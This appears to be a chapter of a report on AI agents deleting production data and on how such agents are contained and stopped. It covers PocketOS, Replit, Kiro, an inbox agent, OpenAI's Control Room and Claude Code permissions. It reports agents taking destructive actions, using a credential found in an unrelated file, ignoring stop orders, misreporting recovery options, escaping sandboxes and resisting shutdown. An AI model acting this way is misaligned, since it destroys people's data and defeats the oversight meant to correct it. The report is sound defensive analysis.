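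Checking has also become slower as models have improved. Lebleu says in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* that invented references are now much rarer, but citations that do not support the text are "extremely commonplace". A volunteer can spot an invented book quickly but has to read a real source to find out that it does not support a sentence.

Lebleu has worked with Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, to estimate the scale of the problem. The software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. These figures include text that people pasted from chatbots, so they do not measure the number of agents. Lebleu regards them as a minimum and is unsure whether the decline came from the new rules or from models whose text is harder to detect.

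Editors have found some ways to save effort. Administrators can now quickly delete AI-generated articles that meet certain criteria, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. A volunteer has also built an AI tool that compares articles with their cited sources, but the tool makes mistakes.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, described harm that editors cannot undo by restoring an earlier version of a page. It had found unapproved edits that it attributed to OpenAI's agents, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). Almost all were test edits on practice pages, but a few targeted the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites.

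The agents also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikimedia's data query service in May. OpenAI said it appreciated the findings and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity, according to Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026).

Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, objected that the foundation had to pay for the extra load and spend time working out whose agents were responsible. By contrast, a company that lets an agent change its own ledger pays for its own checking. Deckelmann asked AI companies to make their agents easy for websites to identify, as Wikipedia's bot policy already requires of bot operators.

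## The deleted PocketOS database: what an agent is permitted to reach

A company can make its software refuse anything an agent is not supposed to do, provided it knows what each of its credentials allows. PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms, did not know what all of its credentials allowed. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, which writes and runs programs for a developer, found a PocketOS credential in a file and used it to delete the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was working on a routine task, and nobody had asked for or approved the deletion.

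Some later reports confuse the companies involved. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud, but the credential belonged to a Railway account. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, describes Cursor, the code editor that ran the agent, as a product of Railway, which hosted the database. Cursor and Railway are separate companies. The accounts closest to the event are by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). They agree on what the agent did but disagree on what Railway's credentials could have prevented.

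### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before releasing them to production, the version customers use. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data.

Railway would accept that command only with a valid token. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. He writes that Railway didn't warn him that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

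The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete one volume, which it identified by its ID. The volume held the production database.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Like TomWikiAssist's blog post, this reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions, which Crane says matches both Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. The rule forbade destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, it did not cover deleting a database volume, which is not a Git command. A better rule might have changed what the model did, but the model could still have broken it, and Railway would then have run the command.

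Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop destructive tool calls. Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on their part in the deletion by the time PocketOS got its data back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

### Why Railway ran the command at once

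Railway's customers could delete a volume through its website or through its API, the interface for other software. Railway kept volumes deleted on the website for 48 hours so that customers could restore them, but it deleted volumes immediately when the command came through the API. Abdelwahab explains that customers' deployment scripts relied on immediate deletion. This suits a script, because it cannot answer a confirmation prompt and its author has already decided what it will delete. The agent used the same API, but no person had decided in advance what it would delete.

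Railway already knew that this difference could make a mistaken deletion permanent. Eleven days earlier, a customer had found two volumes attached at the same place, which stopped a database from starting. The customer deleted the wrong one through the API, as antjanlaban (2026) reported on Railway's support forum in *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website.

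Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", meaning it gives full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and says that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, though he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious.

| Kind of access | What it covers | Could it have deleted the volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in every workspace the user belongs to | Yes; the agent used one of these |
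| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Yes, if it covered the production environment |
| OAuth, for outside apps acting for a user | Whatever the user has agreed to | Only if the user had agreed to it |

All three kinds of token restrict where the holder can act. Abdelwahab also mentions limits on what the holder can do, but only for OAuth. PocketOS's web addresses presumably belonged to its live service, so even a project token for managing them would have had to cover the production environment, and might have been able to delete the database there. Crane could have chosen a narrower token but, going by Abdelwahab's description, not one that could only manage web addresses.

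### Where the backups were

Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, according to Crane, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them all. The newest backup he could find elsewhere was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

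The missing data still existed in the "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site in case a data centre fails. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told Leib that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back.

PocketOS therefore spent about two days without data that Railway could restore in half an hour. Crane had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes, yet more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Public summaries can be out of date about whether the data was recovered. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports the deletion of all backups and "significant data loss".

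### Replit: an agent in development with access to production

Nine months earlier, an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a customer's production database. The customer, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin, was trying the product in a 12-day experiment. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes.

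The PocketOS agent had to find a credential before it could reach production, but Replit's agent already had access. In a post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". Within days, Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that new apps now start with a clean production database, and that the agent's changes go to the development database until a developer moves them across by hand. Replit also planned to let the agent help with that move, which would bring it closer to production again.

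The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. It was wrong, and he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Replit (2025) gave the agent access to its documentation in an update on 1 August. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on records he could restore. After an agent damages a system, somebody should check the recovery options without relying on the agent.

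### Kiro: an agent with an engineer's permissions

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to repair a test environment, because nobody depends on it.

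Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only the service that customers use to review their cloud spending, in one region, and that no customer had asked about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

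Amazon's explanation and the Financial Times's account of what happened in December can both be right. The excessive permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second approval that such changes normally require. An engineer may hold broad permissions for emergencies and rarely use them, but an agent that inherits those permissions can use them in any task.

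AWS has since required peer review for access to production. The Stack notes that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

### The PocketOS sequence with each control in place

Two of the controls below have some evidence from actual use. PocketOS recovered using a backup the agent couldn't reach, and Railway has since applied delayed deletion to API commands. For the other controls, we can only estimate from this case where they would have stopped the agent.

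Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would have had only the staging files and whatever access its staging task required. If a sandbox had hidden all other files, the agent would not have found the token, and its task would have failed, leaving a developer to sort it out. If the agent had found the token but the token could only manage web addresses, Railway would have rejected the deletion. PocketOS could have set up the sandbox itself, but it needed Railway to offer the narrower token.

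Separate credentials for staging and production would have stopped the agent only if it could not reach a production credential. A token that worked only in staging would have failed on a production volume, but PocketOS's account token worked in both environments, even though staging was already separate. Developers often keep staging and production credentials on the same computer because they work on both environments.

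**Short-lived tokens.** If the token had expired an hour after Crane used it to change a web address, Railway would have rejected the agent's command. Expiry limits the risk from old credentials left in files, but it would do little about a token issued for the agent's current task, because the deletion took only nine seconds.

Railway checked the agent's call, but the command passed because the token was valid and its authority covered deletion. Checking permission at every call helps only if the check applies a narrower rule, such as "this agent may change staging only", and the agent cannot go around it. A check inside PocketOS's approved tools would have missed this command because the agent sent it to Railway directly. Either Railway has to apply the rule, or a sandbox has to stop the agent from calling Railway directly.

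Railway offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools. Abdelwahab says that with this connection it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue". This can be true only if the agent uses the connection and has no other token. Railway also lets administrators disable some actions for other team members. At the time of his post, the two available settings covered public web addresses and network connections, and neither would have blocked the deletion.

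Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that the agent cannot give, and his examples include typing the volume's name. An agent can type a name, so that would not have stopped the one that deleted the database, but a code sent to Crane's phone would have. Confirmation by email would work for most coding agents, but not for one that reads the mailbox.

Railway now waits 48 hours before it carries out deletions requested through the API. Under this rule, the agent's command would still have succeeded and the database might still have gone offline, but Crane, who noticed within minutes, could have undone the deletion himself.

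The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is gone for good on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen, although Railway emails a link for restoring it. The delay can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway customer meirelon saw volumes still listed after deleting them, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent might make the same mistake and look for another way to delete them. The delay also covers only whole volumes. If an agent tells the database itself to empty the reservations table, no volume is deleted and the 48-hour delay never starts.

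If PocketOS had kept a recent backup that the agent could not delete, the agent would still have deleted the database, but PocketOS could have restored it from that backup on Friday. Such a backup has to be stored where no credential the agent can access can be used to delete it.

A backup with a different company gives further protection. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, which kept its data only because it had a backup with another provider, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). On 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline.

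### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring a backup undoes every change made since the backup, including the correct ones. If the company in the invoice example restored its ledger to its state at seven in the evening, it would lose the agent's 2,376 correct entries along with the 24 wrong ones. That loss may be acceptable when the whole database has been deleted. When only some entries are wrong, the company needs an audit log that shows the old and new value of each change, so it can reverse the wrong ones individually.

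Other systems keep their own records. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks. The recovery on Sunday presumably spared him much of that work, although PocketOS would still have had to merge in whatever its customers had entered since Friday.

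### Later deletions in 2026

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, on a Russian security news site, that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test database and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

The September case rests on a single Reddit post, which has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (2026), a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair copies of some programs and leave the working files alone. The test copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

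The developer used Git, but its stored history was on the same computer, and the agent deleted that too. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but could not restore them. If the story is accurate, the developer, like PocketOS, had neither a test environment with no route to the live one nor a backup stored elsewhere. A sandbox that blocked changes to the live files would have made the clean-up fail at the first junction.

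### What incident collections can count

The AI Incident Database groups press reports by the event they describe. Its *Railway API* page lists three reports on PocketOS, and its Kiro entry lists Amazon's rebuttal alongside the news stories. Such collections show that a type of failure has happened and help people find competing accounts, but they are less useful for judging how often it happens.

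A collection of failures cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because it does not show how many agents have access to production systems or how many deletions they carry out correctly. Publicity also affects which failures are included. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April got one reply from Railway's staff. If collections hold many agent errors and few human ones, the reason may be what journalists find interesting. A rise from one year to the next could come from wider use of agents or closer press attention, even if each agent fails as often as before.

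Even at one company, the number of AI incidents can be uncertain. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week, and the company held a mandatory meeting about them, according to Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" tied to AI-assisted changes, but that Amazon said only one incident had directly involved AI tools.

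### Are these ordinary operating errors?

Amazon said of Kiro that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool", or with a manual action. The case of the customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume supports this view, because the customer used the same command as the PocketOS agent and was also trying to repair something else. The account of Google Cloud's 2024 deletion does not mention an AI agent either. Amazon added that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools. Outsiders cannot check this without the company's figures, and they cannot refute it from the incident collections.

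The objection is right about the remedies. Narrow permissions, separate test systems and offsite backups predate AI agents, and a competent engineer would have recommended them to PocketOS even if it had only staff and scripts to control. A company that already applies them strictly may need to change little when it introduces an agent.

Many companies apply access limits loosely and rely on people to use only the access they need. A developer who comes across a token for managing web addresses will normally leave it alone when working on something else. A script that meets a credential mismatch stops with an error. The PocketOS agent instead searched for another credential and tried it on a command that had nothing to do with web addresses. The token's excessive permissions were an ordinary configuration error, and they would probably have stayed harmless as long as everyone who used the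 token knew what it was for.

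## The inbox agent that would not stop: how a shutdown has to work

The agent that deleted the PocketOS database took nine seconds, so nobody could have interrupted it. A person watching a slower agent has time to intervene, but also needs a control that works. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched an agent delete email from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. Her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and used OpenClaw, the same software as TomWikiAssist.

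### "Don't action until I tell you to"

The agent was already archiving old email in some of Yue's accounts when she asked it to look at another inbox. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware). A similar arrangement had worked for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox".

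In the real inbox, the agent began deleting every email older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue typed "Do not do that". The agent kept planning deletions, and she typed "STOP OPENCLAW", as ITC.ua's *ИИ-агент OpenClaw, несмотря на запрет, массово удалил письма директора Meta* recounts from her screenshots. She then ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes by hand.

Nearly everything known about the case comes from Yue's posts on X. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only an attempt to delete them. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* raises the possibility that none of it happened, but the only reason it gives is surprise that she never typed the word "stop"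 by itself.

### How the instruction disappeared

Yue blamed a process called compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, which has to hold the conversation and every email the agent reads. When the window fills up, the software replaces the older text with a shorter version, and the agent continues from that.

Yue's condition was seven words long and shared the context window with the contents of a large inbox. If the shorter version kept the task but dropped the condition, the agent had no instruction to wait before clearing the inbox. The toy inbox may have been too small to fill the window. If so, weeks of good results had never tested whether the instruction would be kept when the window filled.

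This explanation is plausible but not certain. Yue had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed something and wrote that she hadn't figured that part out yet, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent also told her afterwards that it remembered her rule and had broken it, which doesn't fit the idea that the instruction was lost. But Yue had just asked about the rule, so the agent may have got it from her question.

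The agent then wrote the rule into a memory file, which survives compaction, but the model can still fail to follow a written rule. A credential that let the agent read and label email but not delete it would have protected the emails better, because the agent could not have deleted them even after losing the instruction.

### Why a typed "stop" is only more input

When Yue typed "Do not do that", the message was added to the model's next input, along with the task and the emails. The model's output usually follows the latest instruction, but nothing guarantees this.

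The order to stop can also arrive too late. The model reads a new message only when the software next calls it. If its last tool call started a script that deletes 200 emails one after another, the script will finish without any further output from the model.

A typed word can work as a real command if the software checks for it before passing the message to the model. An X user told Yue that OpenClaw does this with the word "stop", and that she should repeat it if several tasks are queued. If OpenClaw recognises only that word on its own, "STOP OPENCLAW" would have gone to the model as ordinary text. A button on her phone that ended the process would have been better, because somebody watching her email disappear should not have to remember the exact wording.

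Text aimed at the model often stops an agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) reports high success rates for a signal planted in a malicious agent's surroundings. But the signal depends on the model's safety training, as does the string that Wikipedia's editors posted to TomWikiAssist.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests. The shutdown mechanism must therefore lie outside the agent's reach. Yue's last resort met this condition well enough, because the computer's operating system ended the processes whatever the model produced, but she had to be in the same room as the computer to use it.

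### A complete shutdown, in order

Ending the processes was probably enough for Yue, since a deleted email does not normally set off work elsewhere. An agent that changes a company's ledger can leave work running or waiting in several places. To shut it down completely, staff would need to do the following:

1. Refuse the agent's new tool calls and switch off its trigger. Software between the agent and the ledger can refuse calls before anyone has found the right process. If the trigger stays on, the next invoice to arrive will start the agent again.
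2. End the agent's process and every process it has started. A script or a second agent that it launched may carry on without it.
3. Revoke its credentials. This catches any process that staff have missed, and any copy of the key that the agent saved elsewhere. Some systems will still accept a short-lived token until it expires.
4. Cancel work that the agent has queued in other systems, such as scheduled payments and unsent emails. Whoever does this needs a separate credential, because the agent's no longer works.
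5. Find what the agent changed, using the audit log, and repair it.

The search for the cause can wait until the agent can do no more damage, as the Knight Capital case showed.

For the first step, the company needs to route all tool calls through a single point. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular recommends such a gateway in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. He wants it mainly for monitoring, so that software can spot a sudden jump in calls or an unusually large data transfer, but it could also refuse calls. A gateway would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent sent its command straight to Railway.

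### A payment that continues without the agent

Suppose the invoice agent enters the plumber's tap at 14,500 euros instead of 1,450, at a company that has set no limit on ledger entries. At 5:50 a.m. the clerk sees that something is wrong. Within five minutes she has refused the agent's tool calls, ended its process and revoked its credential.

At six the payment program starts as usual, finds an invoice for 14,500 euros in the ledger and pays it. The program is separate software with its own credential, so halting the agent has no effect on it. To stop the payment, the clerk would also have had to suspend the payment run or remove the invoice from it.

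By ten past six the money has gone. If she corrects the ledger entry to 1,450 euros, the books will show that the plumber owes the company 13,050 euros, but the money will still be in his account. The bank may be able to withdraw a transfer that it has not yet carried out. After that, the company has to ask for the money back. The plumber will probably return it, since he knows what he charged, but a fraudster who had tricked the agent into changing a supplier's bank details would not.

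The company could give itself more time by delaying payment, much as Railway now delays deletions. If the payment program paid only entries at least one working day old, the clerk could remove the error at any time that morning. Suppliers would wait a day longer for their money.

### From one session to every agent using a model

Staff also have to decide how much to stop. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authority, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. Either can cover a single run or thousands of agents.

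| What stops | When it makes sense | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One session, such as tonight's run through the invoices | The fault seems confined to that run | The unfinished work, and the risk that the agent's other sessions have the same fault |
| One tool, such as "update a supplier's record" | Agents are misusing the tool, or it is faulty | Every task that needs the tool waits or fails, and an agent may try another route |
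| One kind of task, such as anything that runs code | Several agents could do the same damage | Harmless tasks of that kind wait until somebody has reviewed them |
| One agent, in all its sessions | The fault lies in its instructions or permissions | People have to do its work, which for the invoice agent means 200 invoices an hour |
| Every agent that uses a particular model | The fault may lie in the model | Unrelated services stop, including those that were working properly |

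In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. The company says that meeting its new security standards for research brought "great cost and delays".

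OpenAI had also paused internal access to one model trained for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

Shutting down a whole model can also stop agents that are behaving well. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to the public one, Claude Fable 5, did not return until 1 July. No faulty agent prompted the order, but any agent built on Fable 5 would have stopped working for 19 days unless its operator could switch it to another model.

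Stopping one agent without stopping others requires preparation. If three agents share a credential, revoking it stops all three. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a company that sells digital certificates, advises IT departments to list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload its own identity. Staff can then withdraw one agent's access and leave the rest working.

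When staff do not yet know which agent is at fault, they may have to stop more than necessary and restore the harmless parts later, as OpenAI did.

### When an abrupt stop does harm

An abrupt stop was right for Yue's inbox because each deletion was complete in itself, and she would have lost more email by waiting. In other work, stopping at the wrong moment can itself do damage. Perez gives the example of process plants. An abrupt halt there can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order.

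A database migration, which moves records from one system to another, can have the same problem. Suppose an agent moves 40,000 customer records by copying each one to a new database and then deleting the original. If somebody ends its process after 25,000 records, neither database is complete. Staff using the old one will find no account for 25,000 customers, and staff using the new one will find none for the other 15,000.

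A safe stopping state is one in which every change is complete or undone, other systems can carry on, and somebody can see where the work stopped. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state". Perez objects that legal instruments rarely specify what counts as a safe state, so an agent's owner has to work it out for each job.

Databases can help with small jobs by letting software group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent's process ends halfway through a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes.

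However, a transaction in the ledger does not include the bank's side of a payment. If somebody ends the agent's process after it sends a payment but before it records it, the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, and the next run may pay it again. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and having the payment system reject any reference it has already used.

For the migration, the agent could copy 500 records at a time and leave the originals unchanged until staff have compared the two databases. Staff could stop it after any batch and go back to the old database, which would still be complete.

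If a shutdown waits for a safe point, a faulty agent keeps working in the meantime. One answer is to have ordinary software finish or undo the current batch without calling the model again, and to end the process after a minute whatever state the work is in. The operator can also have separate controls for an immediate stop and a pause. In a practitioner's blog post, *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tries out both controls, along with a spending limit and a control that breaks repeated loops.

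The person on duty overnight may not know whether a job is safe to interrupt, so the owner should list in advance the jobs that staff can end immediately.

### Which agents have a documented stop

Buyers cannot always tell from a product's documents whether it can be stopped. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

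Three of these four are business products whose agents can start from a trigger. The index lists IBM watsonx and n8n among the platforms whose agents can respond to events such as a new email or a database change without human involvement. HubSpot's agents can also run in the background without approval once triggered. A stop matters most for these products because there may be nobody watching who could intervene in another way.

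On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A company with one faulty invoice agent would also have to stop the agents that answer customers and order supplies.

Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the controls, so a product without a documented stop may still have one, and a documented stop may not end scripts the agent has started or cancel payments it has queued. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

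Past incidents also suggest that many systems lack a working stop. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional means. The 80% figure is probably too high, because incident collections tend to miss agents that somebody stopped in time.

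### How quickly OpenAI could stop its own agents

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training sandboxes found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

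The monitoring had worked, and somebody saw the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI said the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A faster switch would have made little difference until somebody decided to use it.

OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

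On 9 November the company announced a central system called Control Room, which gives each research job an ID. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request.

According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI put this check where the models run because its research programs change often and many teams write them. A safeguard inside each program would be easy to omit or break.

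Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to stop a job, OpenAI says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to check every request afresh. In 35 seconds, the invoice agent would process about two invoices. The PocketOS agent could have deleted the database in just over a quarter of that time.

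The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. A monitoring system can send the order itself, which avoids the kind of hesitation that took up most of OpenAI's two and a half hours in September, but a false alarm would then stop useful work. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published independent test results to support its own 35-second figure, the number of jobs it has stopped or the number of false alarms.

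CIOL also points out that a job's program may keep running after it loses access to the model, so staff still have to end the processes and revoke the credentials.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again, so an agent cannot keep running by disabling it. However, a technical fault in Control Room can interrupt every job at once, including any halfway through a migration.

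Control Room covers only OpenAI's own research. Raj reports that OpenAI has other systems for the models customers use, and that these can take down a whole deployment. A business that runs its invoice agent on an OpenAI model still has to build its own way to stop that one agent.

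## Claude Code: what happens when people are asked to approve each step

If an agent has to wait for approval before each step, a person can prevent a bad action by refusing it, but only if they read the request. Most of the published evidence on whether people read these requests is about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic measured its own product and has a commercial interest in developers trusting it with longer tasks. Its figures also come mostly from sessions that a developer started and could watch, whereas the overnight invoice agent starts by itself and runs with nobody available to respond.

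### Four designs for permission

Claude Code originally asked before almost every action that could change something. Anthropic has since added other arrangements, and developers can combine them.

| Design | What runs freely | What the software blocks | What reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt before each risky action | Reading files, and a few harmless commands | Nothing, unless the person refuses | Every change to a file and most commands |
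| Lists of allowed and forbidden commands | Anything that matches an "allow" rule | Anything that matches a "deny" rule | Everything else |
| Sandbox (October 2025) | Commands that stay in the working folder and use approved servers | Changes to other files and connections to other servers, until the person allows them | Requests to go outside these limits |
| Auto mode (2026) | Reading, edits inside the project, and other actions that a second model accepts | Actions that the second model judges dangerous or unauthorised | Questions from the agent, and all approvals after repeated blocks |

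### Prompts and lists

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) acknowledges that constantly clicking "approve" can lead to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

These rates do not prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. The steps developers took to avoid the prompts are more telling. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to run without a prompt. Anthropic found that most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask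 again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

Narrower lists are safer, but they can express only some of what developers want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction file with the controls the software can enforce. A permission rule can match a command, a file's location or a web address. It cannot enforce "never commit secrets", an instruction not to save passwords in the shared code, because that depends on what a file contains. The paper reports that an automated classifier estimated that built-in controls covered 16.6% of the written rules, but that human labelling supports a much lower figure. The other rules remain text that the model may fail to follow, like Summer Yue's instruction to wait before touching her email.

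### A sandbox with fewer prompts

In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox that lets Claude Code work within fixed limits without asking for approval. The operating system enforces these limits on every command and any script that a command starts. Claude Code can change files in its current folder and connect to approved servers, but needs the developer's permission to go further.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts would mostly concern attempts to cross the sandbox's boundaries. The figure does not measure how much damage the sandbox prevented, and an agent can still ruin a day's work inside the folder it is allowed to change.

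The web version of Claude Code also keeps the developer's Git credentials outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to send code to a repository, separate software checks the request, including which branch it would change, before attaching the credential. A company could control access to its ledger the same way, so the invoice agent would never hold a credential it could use for something else.

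Anthropic notes that sandboxes need configuring for each new capability and that tasks requiring wider network access break the isolation. It still keeps fixed limits on files, networks and running programs at the centre of its approach. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports the company's argument that safety depends on these limits, and that prompts and the model's own safeguards are not enough.

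### Auto mode: a second model decides

In auto mode, a second model approves actions in place of a person. Reading, searching, and edits inside the project folder do not need its approval. A developer can review and reverse those edits with version control. The second model checks every other action before it runs, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

The model applies more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and bypassing review. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. If an agent gets a login error and starts searching files for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did, auto mode is designed to block the search.

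After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. The session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If the session has no user to ask, the software ends the process.

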